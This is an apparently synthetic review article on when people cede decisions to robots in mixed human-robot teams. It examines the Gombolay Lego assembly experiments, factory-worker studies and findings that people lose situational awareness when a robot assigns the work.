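# When people let robots decide in mixed human-robot teams

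## What it means to cede a decision to a robot

In a mixed human-robot team, people and robots work towards a shared goal and divide the jobs between them. Engineers build such teams for factories, warehouses and harsh environments such as nuclear sites and space. Decision authority is the recognised power to decide how the team will proceed, for instance who does which task. A person cedes authority by letting the robot decide something the person could have decided. Experiments on how people respond to this have had mixed results. In some, people wanted the robot to assign the work, while in others they resisted a robot once the experimenters gave it the title of leader.

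Suppose a worker, a human assistant and a wheeled robot have to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. One of them has to fetch each kit, which means checking the parts at an inspection station and carrying the kit to the building area. Then the same team member or another has to put the parts together. The worker and the assistant can do both jobs, but the robot can only fetch, and it needs two minutes each time. The three share two inspection stations, so they have to take turns, and they must finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it. The team has sixteen jobs in all, and there is no obvious way to divide them.

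In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) set up this workshop in a laboratory with a physical robot and tried three ways of handling task allocation, which means deciding who does which job. In one round, the worker wrote out the whole allocation on paper. In another, the worker picked only their own jobs, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant. In the remaining round, the robot assigned everything. The robot handled sequencing in every round, which means it set the order and timing of the allocated jobs, so even a worker who assigned all sixteen jobs had no say over when anybody would start.

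### Four kinds of deference

Deference here means letting a robot's decision, order or answer prevail over one's own. It includes handing over a decision, complying with an order, conforming to an answer and relying on advice. Studies tend to conflate these, and headlines about the studies do so even more.

A worker who lets the robot allocate tasks does so before any allocation exists. She has no plan of her own to compare with the robot's, and she accepts a procedure for making one. When she relies on the robot's advice instead, she decides case by case. If the robot proposes that the assistant build kit four, she considers the proposal and can accept or reject it. In practice the distinction can blur, because a worker who approves every proposal without reading it keeps her authority in name only.

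A person can make two kinds of error when a robot gives advice. Overreliance is following the robot when it is wrong, as when a worker builds from a kit with a missing brick because the robot reported it complete. Underreliance is rejecting the robot's advice when it is right, as when she sends back a complete kit because she does not believe the robot's count. Trusting the robot more across the board reduces underreliance but increases overreliance. To reduce both, the person has to tell good advice from bad. Measuring either error requires knowing when the robot was right, not just how often the person followed its advice.

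Compliance begins with a request from the robot. *Social Influence*, a research review by Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), defines compliance as acquiescence to a request, where the target recognises that they are being urged to respond in a particular way. In robot research, it means doing what the robot asks when one could refuse. In *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (2013), Cormier, Newman and colleagues had a small humanoid robot act as the experimenter and press people to continue a very tedious job. People who wanted to stop but kept going were obeying the robot even though they disagreed with it.

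People may also follow orders for different reasons. Cialdini and Goldstein distinguish authority based on expertise from authority based on a position in a hierarchy, and psychologists usually use "obedience" to mean following the second kind. A robot with a good scheduling algorithm has a claim to expertise, while a robot that runs an experiment has authority from the role the researchers gave it. The two kinds are hard to separate even among humans. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, people followed instructions to give what they believed were painful electric shocks, and the man in the lab coat who instructed them arguably had both expertise and position.

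Conformity means changing one's answer to match that of others without being asked to. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing a group agree on an answer that was plainly wrong, and some gave the same answer. In the workshop, a worker who has counted eight bricks in a kit would be conforming if she said nine because three robots, one after another, had reported nine.

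Evidence about one of these kinds is weak evidence about the others. A person may be glad to let a robot schedule his work but balk when the same robot orders him to work faster. IEEE Spectrum covered a study by Cormier and colleagues under the headline *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*. The study tested whether participants would obey a robot experimenter in a single session, and fewer than half did. That is weak evidence about obeying a boss, who mostly allocates work, over months, to people who depend on the wage.

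### Stages and degrees

"Letting the robot decide" is also vague about how much the robot does. The field still uses a scheme from *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting on the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree.

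In the workshop, gathering information means finding out how long each worker takes to do each job, which the experimenters timed with a stopwatch in a training round. Analysis means using those times to work out how long a given division of labour would take. Choosing means allocating the jobs. Acting includes telling each worker when to begin, which software did by text message in every round. The three rounds therefore differed only in how the jobs were allocated, so any finding about them concerns only the choosing stage.

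The scheme bases its degrees on a ten-step scale that Sheridan and William Verplank had devised earlier. The more recent grouping in the table's last column comes from *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), which sorts 361 design requirements for human-robot teams by who leads.

| Level | What the robot does | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help with the decision | Human |
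| 2 | Lists all the options | Human |
| 3 | Narrows them down to a few | Human |
| 4 | Suggests one | Human |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Shared |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it in time | Shared |
| 7 | Decides and acts, then informs the person | Robot |
| 8 | Decides and acts, and informs the person if asked | Robot |
| 9 | Decides and acts, and itself decides whether to inform the person | Robot |
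| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Robot |

The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters a good deal, though it looks small. A distracted worker ends up with no schedule at level 5 and with the robot's schedule at level 6.

A system can have different levels of autonomy for different tasks. Mavridou and colleagues find that when something fails, the requirements typically specify that the robot detects the fault by itself, a human chooses the response, and the two share the work of carrying it out. A single rating of the robot's autonomy would hide these differences.

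The names for a robot's role in a team fit this scheme only roughly. A tool may act, but it has no part in choosing. An assistant gathers and analyses information, and may also suggest an action or carry one out once a person approves it (levels 4 and 5). A co-leader decides some questions alone and leaves others to people, so it has no single level. A supervisor chooses at level 7 or above, but may not act at all, because other people carry out its decisions. The scale also leaves out whose work a decision concerns. A robot that picks its own route across the floor without asking is highly autonomous but has authority over nobody, while one that sets a colleague's tasks for the afternoon without asking is a supervisor, even if the team calls it something else.

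Titles are a poor guide to who makes the decisions in a team. Gombolay and colleagues called the participant the leader and the robot the co-leader in all three rounds, including the one in which the leader allocated no tasks. Titles have effects of their own, but an experiment can vary titles and decision authority independently.

How much a worker cedes also depends on who can change the arrangement, whether by returning the allocation of jobs to the worker halfway through a shift or by giving it to the robot when the worker falls behind. *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation* calls the power to make such changes invocation authority, and notes that it can lie with the person, the computer, or both through mutual suggestions and approvals. A worker who can limit the robot to giving advice at any moment has ceded much less than one who cannot, even if the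 robot assigns every job in both cases.

Most design guidance recommends that people keep that power. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, a review of 133 studies of people working with robots or software agents, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) hold that humans must retain the final say in fields such as healthcare and aviation. They also expect agents to take on more leadership and coordination. Both are possible if the agent leads from day to day and a human can overrule it, though this depends on how ready the person is to step in. The five specialists whom Mavridou and colleagues interviewed were less sure that people should always be in control. They pointed to moments of error, uncertainty or time pressure when a robot has to guide a person or briefly take over from them.

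### Measuring deference

The simplest way to find out whether people want a robot to decide is to ask them. Gombolay and colleagues had participants rate their agreement with 21 statements after each round (on a Likert scale), and with three more at the end about whether they would work with the robot again under each arrangement. These ratings are better evidence than an opinion poll because they come from people who have just tried all the options. They don't show what the same people would do if they had to give up something for their choice, such as pay or standing at work. Being willing to work again with a robot that does the scheduling is also not quite the same as wanting to give the scheduling up, and the study bases its claim that people preferred to cede authority partly on the former. (Two open questions came closer, by asking which round people preferred and to whom they would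 give the job of scheduling.) No participant actually ceded a decision, because the experimenters fixed who would allocate the work in each round. A direct test would let participants choose whether to do the scheduling themselves or leave it to the robot.

Time spent obeying measures behaviour, which is harder to fake. In the experiment by Cormier and colleagues, the tedious job was renaming computer files, and UM Today, a University of Manitoba news site, reports that 46% of participants kept at it for 80 minutes after indicating that they wanted to quit. A robot's urging can therefore be enough to keep people at a task they dislike, but the figure does not show whom they were obeying. The researchers raised the possibility that people shift the authority from the robot to a person behind it, and that they take a robot with an odd request to be malfunctioning. Somebody who goes on renaming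 files out of respect for the university raises the measured obedience to the robot, while somebody who stops because the robot seems broken lowers it. The fixed end point also hides differences between participants, because one about to walk out at minute 80 gets the same score as one who would have stayed all day.

Counting refusals shows where a robot's authority ends. But some participants who obeyed had first argued with the robot or tried to avoid the task, and counting only refusals groups them with people who obeyed willingly. Refusals are also ambiguous, since a person may object to the order itself or to taking any order from a robot. Only a comparison with a human who gives the same order can distinguish the two objections. For ethical reasons, researchers can no longer put people through what Milgram did, so robot experiments give people boring tasks instead of asking them to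 inflict apparent harm. We don't know how far results from boring tasks apply to orders with serious consequences.

Studies of conformity and advice usually measure how often people change their answers. A participant answers, learns what the robot says, and answers again. Because people also change their minds unprompted, some participants need to answer twice without hearing the robot. Comparing the two groups shows how much the robot influenced that one judgement, but not whether it convinced people or they went along to avoid conflict. Asking participants again in private helps distinguish the two.

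### How the experiments are built

In a between-subjects design, each participant meets only one condition, such as a robot leader or a human one, and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each participant goes through every condition, and the researchers compare that person's results across conditions. Gombolay and colleagues used both. Who allocated the jobs varied within subjects, because people build Lego at very different speeds and a few quick builders in one group could have skewed the result. The drawback is that people improve with practice. Teams finished the third round about 66 seconds faster than the first, roughly the same as the gap between the rounds in which the robot allocated everything and those in which the worker did. If everyone had met the conditions in the same order, the researchers could not have separated the effect of practice from the effect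 of who allocated the jobs. They therefore spread their 24 participants evenly over all six possible orders. Going through every condition also lets people guess what the study is about, which counterbalancing the order does not prevent.

The between-subjects comparison of robot and human co-leaders is the weaker one because participants were not randomly assigned to a co-leader. The study tested human-only teams in a follow-up to the robot experiment, with new participants, so some difference between the two groups of volunteers could account for part of what it found.

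Many of these experiments also use confederates, people who appear to be ordinary members of the group but act on the researchers' instructions, as the unanimous groups in Asch's experiments did. In the workshop, one of the experimenters always played the assistant and worked at a nearly constant speed, so that no team got a better helper than another. The human co-leader pretended to draw up a schedule with pen and paper while an experimenter ran the robot's algorithm out of sight. The co-leader also fetched kits at the robot's slow pace, which the researchers explained to participants as an extra audit of the parts. The human and robot co-leaders therefore planned almost equally well.

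More often the deception runs the other way, and a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe is acting by itself. Researchers call this the Wizard of Oz method. It let them study robots that could hold a conversation or handle an objection years before any could, so its results show how people act when they believe they are dealing with such a robot, not how well a real one would decide. The obvious weakness is that participants who suspect there is an operator may be deferring to a human. Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues (2016), in *Please continue, we need more data*, included a remote-controlled robot among the authorities they compared and found no effect of perceived autonomy on obedience. The deception may therefore matter less than one would fear, or participants in every condition may really have been obeying the researchers.

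## The assembly experiment in which people preferred the robot to assign the work

The claim that workers prefer to hand over authority to a robot comes from the Lego workshop, which Gombolay and colleagues first described in a 2014 conference paper. In a longer 2015 journal paper, they reported the same sessions and added an experiment in which a human took the robot's place.

Participants gave their highest ratings to the round in which they had no say in the allocation. The researchers had expected people to like sharing the allocation best, because they could pick the jobs that suited them and leave the robot to work out the rest. They also expected that allocating everything would overwhelm people, and that having no say might make them feel devalued.

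The researchers recruited 24 participants, 14 men and 10 women with an average age of 27, through emails and flyers around a university campus. Their robotic teammate was a PR2, a wheeled research robot made by Willow Garage. It drove between pick-up and drop-off points that the researchers had programmed, and they only simulated its inspection of the parts. Since the robot fetched slowly and could not build, its one advantage was in planning. Gombolay and colleagues call it an assistant in the 2014 paper and a co-leader in the 2015 paper, although the sessions were the same, so it is unclear which title, if either, participants heard.

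### How the robot planned the work

The workshop rules also allowed only one person at a time at each of the two building stations, and the team had to finish one particular kit before anybody could start fetching another. Scheduling problems with firm time limits like these are NP-hard, so no known method finds the best schedule quickly in every case. The PR2 used Tercio, an algorithm published by Gombolay and two colleagues in 2013 that aims for a schedule close to the best one.

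Tercio starts from a list of the jobs, the time that each team member needs for each job, and the rules about order, deadlines and stations. It then works as follows:

1. It allocates the jobs so as to balance the workloads, without yet considering their order.
2. It puts the jobs in order by simulating the round from the beginning. Before it commits a team member to a job, it tests whether the job fits with the commitments it has already made. If the test can't guarantee this, it tries the next available job.
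3. It compares the length of the resulting schedule with a target. If the schedule is too long, it goes back to the next-best allocation and puts those jobs in order instead.
4. In this experiment it made 25 such attempts and returned the best schedule.

If the participant had already allocated some or all of the jobs, Tercio kept her choices and planned only what was left. The finished schedule fixed the order of the jobs but left their timing flexible enough that a participant could work up to 25% faster than in training without waiting.

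What counts as a balanced allocation depends on the objective. In both papers the aim is to minimise the heaviest workload, where a workload is the total time that one team member needs for their jobs:

$$\min_{A}\ \max_{a}\ \sum_{j} C_{aj}A_{aj}$$

Here $A_{aj}$ is 1 if team member $a$ gets job $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $C_{aj}$ is the time that $a$ needs for $j$. Suppose that a person and a robot have to fetch four kits, and that each fetch takes the person 60 seconds and the robot 120 seconds. There are five ways to divide the work:

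| Fetches by person | Fetches by robot | Person's workload | Robot's workload | Heaviest | Lightest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 240 s | 0 s | 240 s | 0 s |
| 3 | 1 | 180 s | 120 s | 180 s | 120 s |
| 2 | 2 | 120 s | 240 s | 240 s | 120 s |
| 1 | 3 | 60 s | 360 s | 360 s | 60 s |
| 0 | 4 | 0 s | 480 s | 480 s | 0 s |

Minimising the heaviest workload gives the person three fetches and the robot one. If they work at the same time, they finish in 180 seconds, sooner than with any other split.

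In the journal paper, however, Gombolay and colleagues give a different formula for Tercio's allocation step. It maximises the lightest workload:

$$\max_{A}\ \min_{a}\ \sum_{j} C_{aj}A_{aj}$$

On this formula, giving the person three fetches and the robot one ties with giving them two each, because the lightest workload is 120 seconds either way, even though the team takes a minute longer with two each. The slower plan can even score higher. If the robot needed 100 seconds per fetch, switching to two each would raise the lightest workload from 100 to 120 seconds, but the team would finish after 200 seconds instead of 180.

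The formulas always agree when two workers are equally fast, but the PR2 was much slower than its teammates. The researchers don't comment on the difference between the formulas, and it may be a mistake in the write-up. It probably had little effect on the schedules, since Tercio tried 25 allocations and kept the best one.

### Where the time went

The researchers timed the scheduling and the assembly separately. Scheduling time includes planning by both the participant and the software, but not the time an experimenter needed to type the participant's choices into the computer. Scheduling therefore took somewhat longer than the recorded time whenever participants made any of the choices.

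| Who allocated the jobs | Scheduling | Assembly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant (own jobs) and robot (the rest) | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

On average, the team finished 347 seconds sooner when the robot allocated all the work than when the participant did. Of these, 285 seconds (82%) came from sparing the participant the scheduling, and the other 62 came from faster assembly under a better plan.

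The robot's plans do seem to have been better. Assembly was about 11% faster than when participants allocated the jobs themselves. If it made no difference who allocated them, a gap that large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time (p = 0.02). In the abstracts of both papers, the researchers give p < 0.001 for their claim that the robot outperformed people, but that figure fits only the scheduling times, not the assembly times.

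The large share for scheduling partly reflects the set-up. Participants spent over five minutes planning less than ten minutes of work, and each made a full allocation only once, so they had no chance to get quicker at it. A factory might use one plan many times. If a team planned once and built ten models, and the gap in assembly time stayed the same, the robot would save 285 seconds of planning and 620 seconds of assembly. The quality of the plan would then matter more than the time it took to make. The robot's own scheduling time was exactly 30 seconds in every round, which suggests a fixed allowance rather than a measurement.

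### What participants said they preferred

At the end, participants said they were most keen to work with the robot again if it would allocate all the jobs, less keen if they would share the allocation with it, and least keen if they had to allocate them all themselves. Each difference was statistically significant in both papers.

Participants' ratings after each round are harder to interpret. They did not favour sharing over full robot allocation on any statement. In the 2014 paper, Gombolay and colleagues found that full robot allocation did significantly better than sharing on two statements. Participants were more satisfied with the team's performance, and they agreed more that the team had done the tasks in the least time possible. In the 2015 paper, the list grew to seven statements, including that the robot and the participant understood each other.

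The participants were the same 24 people, but many of the p-values had changed, and the researchers do not explain why. For the statement "I would work with the robot the next time", the value fell from 0.064 to 0.008. The statement about mutual understanding should not be on the list, because its p-value is 0.036 and the researchers required a value below about 0.017 to account for making three comparisons. The two statements that meet that threshold in both papers concern how well and how fast the team worked, so the most reliable of these ratings show that participants noticed the efficiency.

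When participants explained their preferences in their own words, most supported a robot that allocates the work, though neither paper gives a count. One had found it a headache to compare times and plan for three workers. Another liked that the robot kept the team leader's ego out of the schedule.

Others objected. "There is something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers," one wrote. Another predicted that workers would resent taking instructions from a robot, and that their poor morale would waste as much time as the robot saved. Participants who preferred to share the allocation said they enjoyed some jobs more than others, and one was willing to finish slightly later in order to pick them. Some suggested an arrangement the experiment had not included, in which the robot would assign the work but people could override it when they felt overwhelmed or bored.

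The researchers had also expected participants to be more satisfied when they spent less time idle. They ranked the three arrangements by each participant's preference and compared the ranks with how long the participant was idle in each round. The correlation was weak (r = 0.125) and not statistically significant. With 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. But if participants liked the robot's schedules because they disliked waiting, one would expect some sign of it here.

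### The work people gave themselves

In the same sessions, people gave themselves more work than the robot gave them. Gombolay and Shah (2014), in *Challenges in Collaborative Scheduling of Human-Robot Teams*, report that participants took on an average of 401 seconds of work when they allocated every job and 399 seconds when they picked only their own, compared with 352 seconds when the robot decided. Their teams also finished later when people had more control.

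Gombolay and Shah leave the reason open. Participants may have doubted their teammates' abilities, or wanted to be generous or to secure an important role for themselves. In the journal paper, Gombolay and colleagues suggest the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long they will need for tasks and overestimate how long others will. That explanation doesn't fit the set-up very well, because the experimenters had given participants a list of how long each team member took for each job. Participants may have expected to beat their own training times, which would have been reasonable given how much people improved with practice.

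Participants also organised their work differently depending on how much of the allocation they controlled. Those who allocated everything often had a teammate fetch the parts they would build with. Those who picked only their own jobs tended to fetch their own parts, which made them less dependent on the team. In the 2014 conference paper, Gombolay and colleagues measured this by counting how often a participant's jobs could go ahead without waiting for someone else. When participants picked only their own jobs, 58% worked more independently than they did under the robot's allocation, compared with 38% when they allocated everything. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.043), and the researchers had not predicted it. It makes sense, since a participant who left a fetch to the robot could not know who would do it, and fetching the parts herself removed that uncertainty.

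The journal paper also claims that participants monopolised the robot by having it fetch mostly for them, but the published numbers don't clearly support this. When the robot allocated the work, it fetched more kits for the assistant than for the participant in 6 of 24 rounds. The researchers compare this with 20 of 24 rounds in a condition they do not name. If that was the condition in which participants allocated all the work, they had the robot fetch mostly for the assistant more often than the robot itself chose to, which would contradict the claim.

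### The same experiment with a human co-leader

To test whether the preference for being assigned work was specific to robots, Gombolay and colleagues repeated the three rounds with new participants and a human co-leader, whose schedule secretly came from Tercio. Scheduling took 220 seconds when participants allocated everything, 106 when they shared the task, and 30 when they left it to the co-leader. Participants again rated the team's performance and speed highest when they allocated nothing, but their ratings didn't differ significantly between rounds on any other statement. They were no keener to work with the co-leader again when the co-leader assigned all the jobs.

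The preference is hard to explain by speed alone. The human co-leader also saved participants several minutes of planning, and participants noticed that the team worked well, but they did not become more willing to have that person back.

One possible explanation is that participants already liked the human co-leader, so their ratings may have had little room to improve. They agreed more strongly than the robot's teammates had that their co-leader liked and appreciated them, that the two of them trusted and respected each other, and that the co-leader was necessary to the work. They gave these higher ratings even though the human was no faster and planned no better. A robot that only fetches slowly gives people few reasons to want to work with it again, so planning well improves their opinion of it more than it would improve their opinion of a human.

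Gombolay and colleagues similarly conclude that authority over the allocation affected people's view of the robot more than their view of the human on 16 of 21 statements. But their test is weak. For each statement, they paired every participant in the robot experiment with every participant in the human one and checked whose ratings varied more across the three rounds. The test wrongly treats the resulting 576 pairs, drawn from 48 people, as independent observations, so it exaggerates how certain the result is. It also does not distinguish participants whose ratings rose as the robot gained authority from those whose ratings fell.

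The extra work people had taken on with the robot did not reappear consistently. When participants picked only their own jobs, those with a human co-leader took on about 11% less work than the software would have given them, while those with the robot took on about 12% more. The two co-leaders were equally slow, so the robot's slowness can't explain the difference. People may have been more comfortable leaving work to a human they trusted, though differences between the two groups of volunteers could also explain the result.

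### Speed, effort and authority

Gombolay and colleagues conclude that workers would rather be part of an efficient team than have a role in scheduling if that role makes the team less efficient. This is plausible, and several participants gave efficiency as their reason, but the experiment can't establish it because the robot's authority always coincided with a faster round and less effort for the participant. The researchers also advise designers to give robots as much autonomy as possible in coordinating a team.

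Speed and effort are easy to confuse here. The researchers did not tell participants how long their rounds had taken, and a saving of one minute in ten is harder to notice while building Lego than five minutes of comparing columns of numbers. Someone who preferred the robot's round may have been glad to skip an arithmetic problem, and might have been just as glad to get a printed schedule.

An experiment could separate the robot's authority from its benefits by offering participants the benefits alone. For example, the software could propose a full schedule within 30 seconds, and the participant could approve or change it. If people still preferred to have the robot impose the same schedule, they would be expressing a wish to give up authority. Another experiment could make the robot plan slowly and badly and test whether anyone still wanted it in charge. Gombolay and colleagues tested neither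 arrangement, and they never made participants choose between a say in their work and a quicker finish.

The instructions also favoured the robot. The researchers told participants to make an efficient allocation quickly, to keep the total time down. A participant who followed these instructions closely would judge each round by its efficiency, which was the software's strength. Real workers also care about whether they like their tasks, what they are learning and how tired they are, none of which affected Tercio's allocations.

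Participants also had none of the extra knowledge about the work that experienced workers often have and the software lacked. Gombolay and colleagues cite research on aircraft carrier decks, where veteran operators planned quickly using rules of thumb and sometimes outperformed optimisation algorithms. Where people can plan better than the robot, letting it assign the work would slow the team down.

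The effect of the robot's body is also uncertain. The researchers chose a physical robot over a virtual assistant because earlier studies had found that embodiment affects how people work with a system. But they did not compare the PR2 with software alone, and the robot's instructions reached the team as text messages, so people may have preferred automatic scheduling in general.

The researchers point out that their participants were students and young professionals whose livelihoods were not threatened by robots. Each participant spent a single 90-minute session in the workshop. Someone who works beside a robot for years may develop strong preferences for particular jobs, and the researchers call for a long-term study and for one with manufacturing workers. They add that a robot that could fetch and build as fast as its teammates might seem more like an equal. In *Computational design of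 mixed-initiative human–robot teaming that considers human factors*, Gombolay, Bair and colleagues (2017) still treat the workshop experiment as evidence that people prefer to delegate scheduling. But they acknowledge that it did not test whether people lose track of what the team is doing, and their later experiments found that people do.

### Later studies and factory workers

In *An Empirical Study on Workers' Preferences in Human–Robot Task Assignment*, Schmidbauer, Zafari and colleagues (2023) object that people who may never work with a robot on a factory floor are a poor guide to those who will. They recruited 25 experienced shop-floor workers and had them assemble a product from a small electronics manufacturer together with a physical robot arm. The system had already divided the tasks in one scenario, while the worker decided in the other. A screen showed the tasks in three lanes,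 one for the human, one for the robot, and one for tasks that either could do, which the worker assigned before starting.

The workers preferred to allocate the tasks themselves and were more satisfied with the result. They tended to give the robot manual tasks and keep cognitive ones. EAPRIL's *Learning task sharing in human robot interaction* (2022), an account of the same project with 25 workers, adds that they felt more in control and more competent when they allocated the tasks.

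The results may differ because of the choice participants faced as well as who the participants were. Schmidbauer and colleagues compared the workers' own allocation with a fixed one, whereas Gombolay and colleagues compared it with one that the software had tailored to each team member's speed. Dividing a few tasks between one person and one robot arm is also much easier than dividing sixteen jobs among three team members who share stations, as in the Lego workshop, so the factory workers could keep their authority without a long planning session. The students and the factory workers might each have chosen differently in the other experiment. Finding out would require a study that varies both the participants and the difficulty of the planning, and no study mentioned here does.

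Other experiments also suggest that people value some influence. Tausch, Peifer and colleagues (2022), in *Human–robot interaction*, had 87 people manufacture goods with a robot in a laboratory and varied how much say participants had in allocating the work. They report that having influence improved autonomy. Someone can feel autonomous without preferring the arrangement overall, because they may enjoy the freedom to plan but still find the planning a nuisance.

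People seem to dislike directing a robot's every move. Schmidbauer and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants preferred a robot that acted partly on its own to one that needed an instruction for each action. They also describe a small study that shows why relying on stated preferences is risky. Its 12 participants divided four transport and measurement tasks between themselves and a robot over four rounds. Some said they would prefer to give the robot tasks with many measurements, then gave it the task with the fewest.

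*Maybe adaptive (not adaptable) automation in production* (2025) examined control over a robot's speed, not over the allocation of tasks. In the experiment, 27 people assembled gearboxes with a physical robot. For one group, the robot adjusted its speed automatically according to how close they were. A second group set the speed with buttons, and a comparison group worked at a fixed speed. The group with automatic adjustment was the fastest and reported being more absorbed in the work. The group with buttons reported more autonomy but also found the work more demanding. No setup was consistently best, and because the groups were so small, the researchers present these results as starting points for further tests. Still, the pattern fits the Lego workshop, where the arrangement that gave people more control also gave them more to do.

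In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people built Tangram figures, which are puzzles made of flat geometric pieces, while a robot moved some of the pieces. In one condition, people could influence the division of work by voice. In the other, the robot set the pace and decided the division of work, partly from the distance between the person's hand and the pieces. Only one participant preferred to let the robot decide. Among the others, one said they preferred to decide what to do, and another said the task went faster when they had a say, so here efficiency was a reason to prefer human control. Only 31% of participants could tell what the robot had based its decisions on. The participant who preferred to let it decide did not understand its reasons either, but trusted it because they believed it was optimising the collaboration.

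## What people lose when the robot decides

Planning a team's work is tedious, but the planner learns who will be doing what. A worker who lets a robot assign the jobs may lose track of her team, end up with jobs she dislikes and feel less responsible for the result. Researchers have looked for each of these effects with physical robots, mostly in single sessions with students, but much of what people say about failures and blame concerns aircraft, software or imagined cases.

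### Losing track of the team

In 2017, Gombolay and colleagues used the Lego workshop again to test situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening in the task, what teammates are doing and what comes next. They kept the same PR2 robot and three ways of allocating jobs, but this time each of the 20 participants worked under only one of the three, and none knew that a test was coming.

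Once the schedule was ready, participants had three minutes to study it. About 200 seconds into the work, an experimenter stopped the team and handed out a questionnaire with a list of 14 jobs. Participants marked which jobs each team member was doing, had just finished, had done so far and would do later. The method comes from aviation research, where experimenters blank the displays of a flight simulator and ask the pilot to recall the state of the aircraft.

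The researchers counted both the jobs that a participant marked wrongly and those she missed:

$$\text{mistakes} = \sum_{a}\left(|R_a \setminus C_a| + |C_a \setminus R_a|\right)$$

Here $R_a$ is the set of jobs the participant marked for team member $a$, and $C_a$ is the correct set. If the assistant is building kit A and the participant marks kit D, she makes two mistakes, because she named a wrong job and missed the right one. If the robot is idle and she marks it as fetching, she makes one mistake.

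| Who allocated the jobs | Mistakes about current jobs | Mistakes about all jobs done so far |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | 1.00 | 3.38 |
| Participant (own jobs) and robot (the rest) | 0.67 | 6.67 |
| Robot | 2.13 | 7.88 |

In the experiment by Gombolay and colleagues, people knew least about current and past jobs when the robot allocated everything. For current jobs, their awareness was significantly worse than under shared allocation, but not significantly worse than when the participant allocated the work. For past jobs, it was significantly worse than when the participant allocated the work, but not significantly worse than under shared allocation. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that awareness falls as the robot's autonomy rises, but with about seven people per group, the experiment can't show that each step towards robot control reduces awareness.

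The scores for past jobs are surprisingly bad, since the team can't have finished many jobs in 200 seconds. Some participants may have marked planned jobs as finished.

Participants who had allocated every job were also more confident than the other two groups that they knew what the team was doing. People who followed the robot's plan therefore seem to have realised that they knew less. But those who shared the allocation were also less confident than those who had allocated everything, even though they made the fewest mistakes about current jobs. Confidence may come as much from having made the plan as from knowing what is going on.

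Less time spent with the plan could explain the lost awareness more simply than lost authority does. Participants who allocated the jobs spent several minutes working through them, then had three minutes to review the schedule. Those who left everything to the robot had only the three-minute review. If time accounts for the difference, a longer briefing might remove it, but no one in the experiment received one.

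### Taking back control

Losing awareness of what teammates are doing may do little harm while the schedule works. A worker who follows the robot's text messages can still build the right kit at the right time. But if the robot breaks down, somebody has to divide up the remaining jobs. Suppose a kit left its shelf eight minutes ago, nobody has built it yet, and the workshop's rules require it to be finished within the next two minutes. A worker who doesn't know this may send the only free builder to another kit and miss the deadline.

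Mica Endsley, who devised the pilots' test, distinguishes three levels of situational awareness, and this worker needs all of them. She has to perceive which kits are finished, understand what that means for the schedule, and project what will happen if she changes it. She has to catch up on all this when she has the least time.

The evidence that people do badly at such moments comes mostly from other kinds of automation. Gombolay and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Endsley and David Kaber, who found that people performed better with more automation while it worked, but much worse when it failed. They also cite accident reports that link lost awareness in highly automated aircraft to hundreds of deaths. Kaber and Endsley had earlier listed other reasons why people struggle to step in. People may fail to notice the problem, trust the machine too much, or have lost the skill to do its job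 by hand. A worker who has not made a schedule for a year could have all these difficulties even if she knows exactly where every kit is.

The 2017 experiment did not test how well people take over from the robot, because the team never went back to work after the questionnaire. Participants answered a question about who would do the remaining jobs if the robot were no longer available, and they rated whether they knew enough to produce a new schedule. These answers would matter most in a breakdown, but the paper does not report them. Judging from aviation, poor awareness would plausibly lead to a poor takeover in such a team, but nobody measured this in the workshop.

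Because of this result, the researchers stopped recommending as much robot autonomy as possible. They advised people to keep the main decision authority wherever they are likely to have to step in, or where stepping in badly would have serious consequences.

People can also struggle to keep control once they have taken it, as Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin found in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019). In their study, 12 volunteers used a physical robot to search a university building for "victims" (stuffed animals) and hazard signs. They could drive the robot by joypad or let it navigate by itself. In one round they drove throughout. In another they could switch modes whenever they liked, and in a third the software could switch as well.

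Operators finished in 328 seconds on average when only they could switch control, against 366 seconds when they drove throughout. When the software could switch control too, they took 350 seconds, which was not significantly different from either. The software's designers had assumed that an operator who was doing well would stay close to the planned path. But operators sometimes left the path for good reasons, such as reading a sign up close, and the software then treated the detour as poor performance and took over.

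The operators also had to switch more often themselves. The average number of switches rose from about 9 to 15 when the software could take over, and the software made only 3 or 4 of the 15. Operators probably made some of the extra switches to take control back. In an earlier experiment with a simulated robot, the same arrangement had improved performance and reduced workload, so letting software take over is not always a bad idea. However, these operators each drove a single robot, and it had no authority over their own work.

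When a robot fails, it may also be unclear who should step in. In *Helping or watching it happen* (2026), people played a turn-taking game with a physical robot called Epi. When Epi made mistakes, some participants directed their requests or gaze to the researcher instead of the robot. The researcher sometimes stepped in, but there may be no researcher on a factory floor.

### Getting the jobs one likes

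A worker who lets the robot assign the work can no longer pick her own jobs, but the robot can still take her wishes into account. In a second experiment in the 2017 paper, Gombolay and colleagues had the PR2 assign the work in every round and varied how it treated people's preferences. Before each of three rounds, 18 participants told the robot whether they preferred fetching or building, and 14 of them preferred building. In one round, the robot gave them at most one job of the kind they disliked. In another, it gave them at most one job of the kind they liked. In the third, it ignored their preferences. The researchers chose schedules of about the same length so that no round would seem better just because it was quicker.

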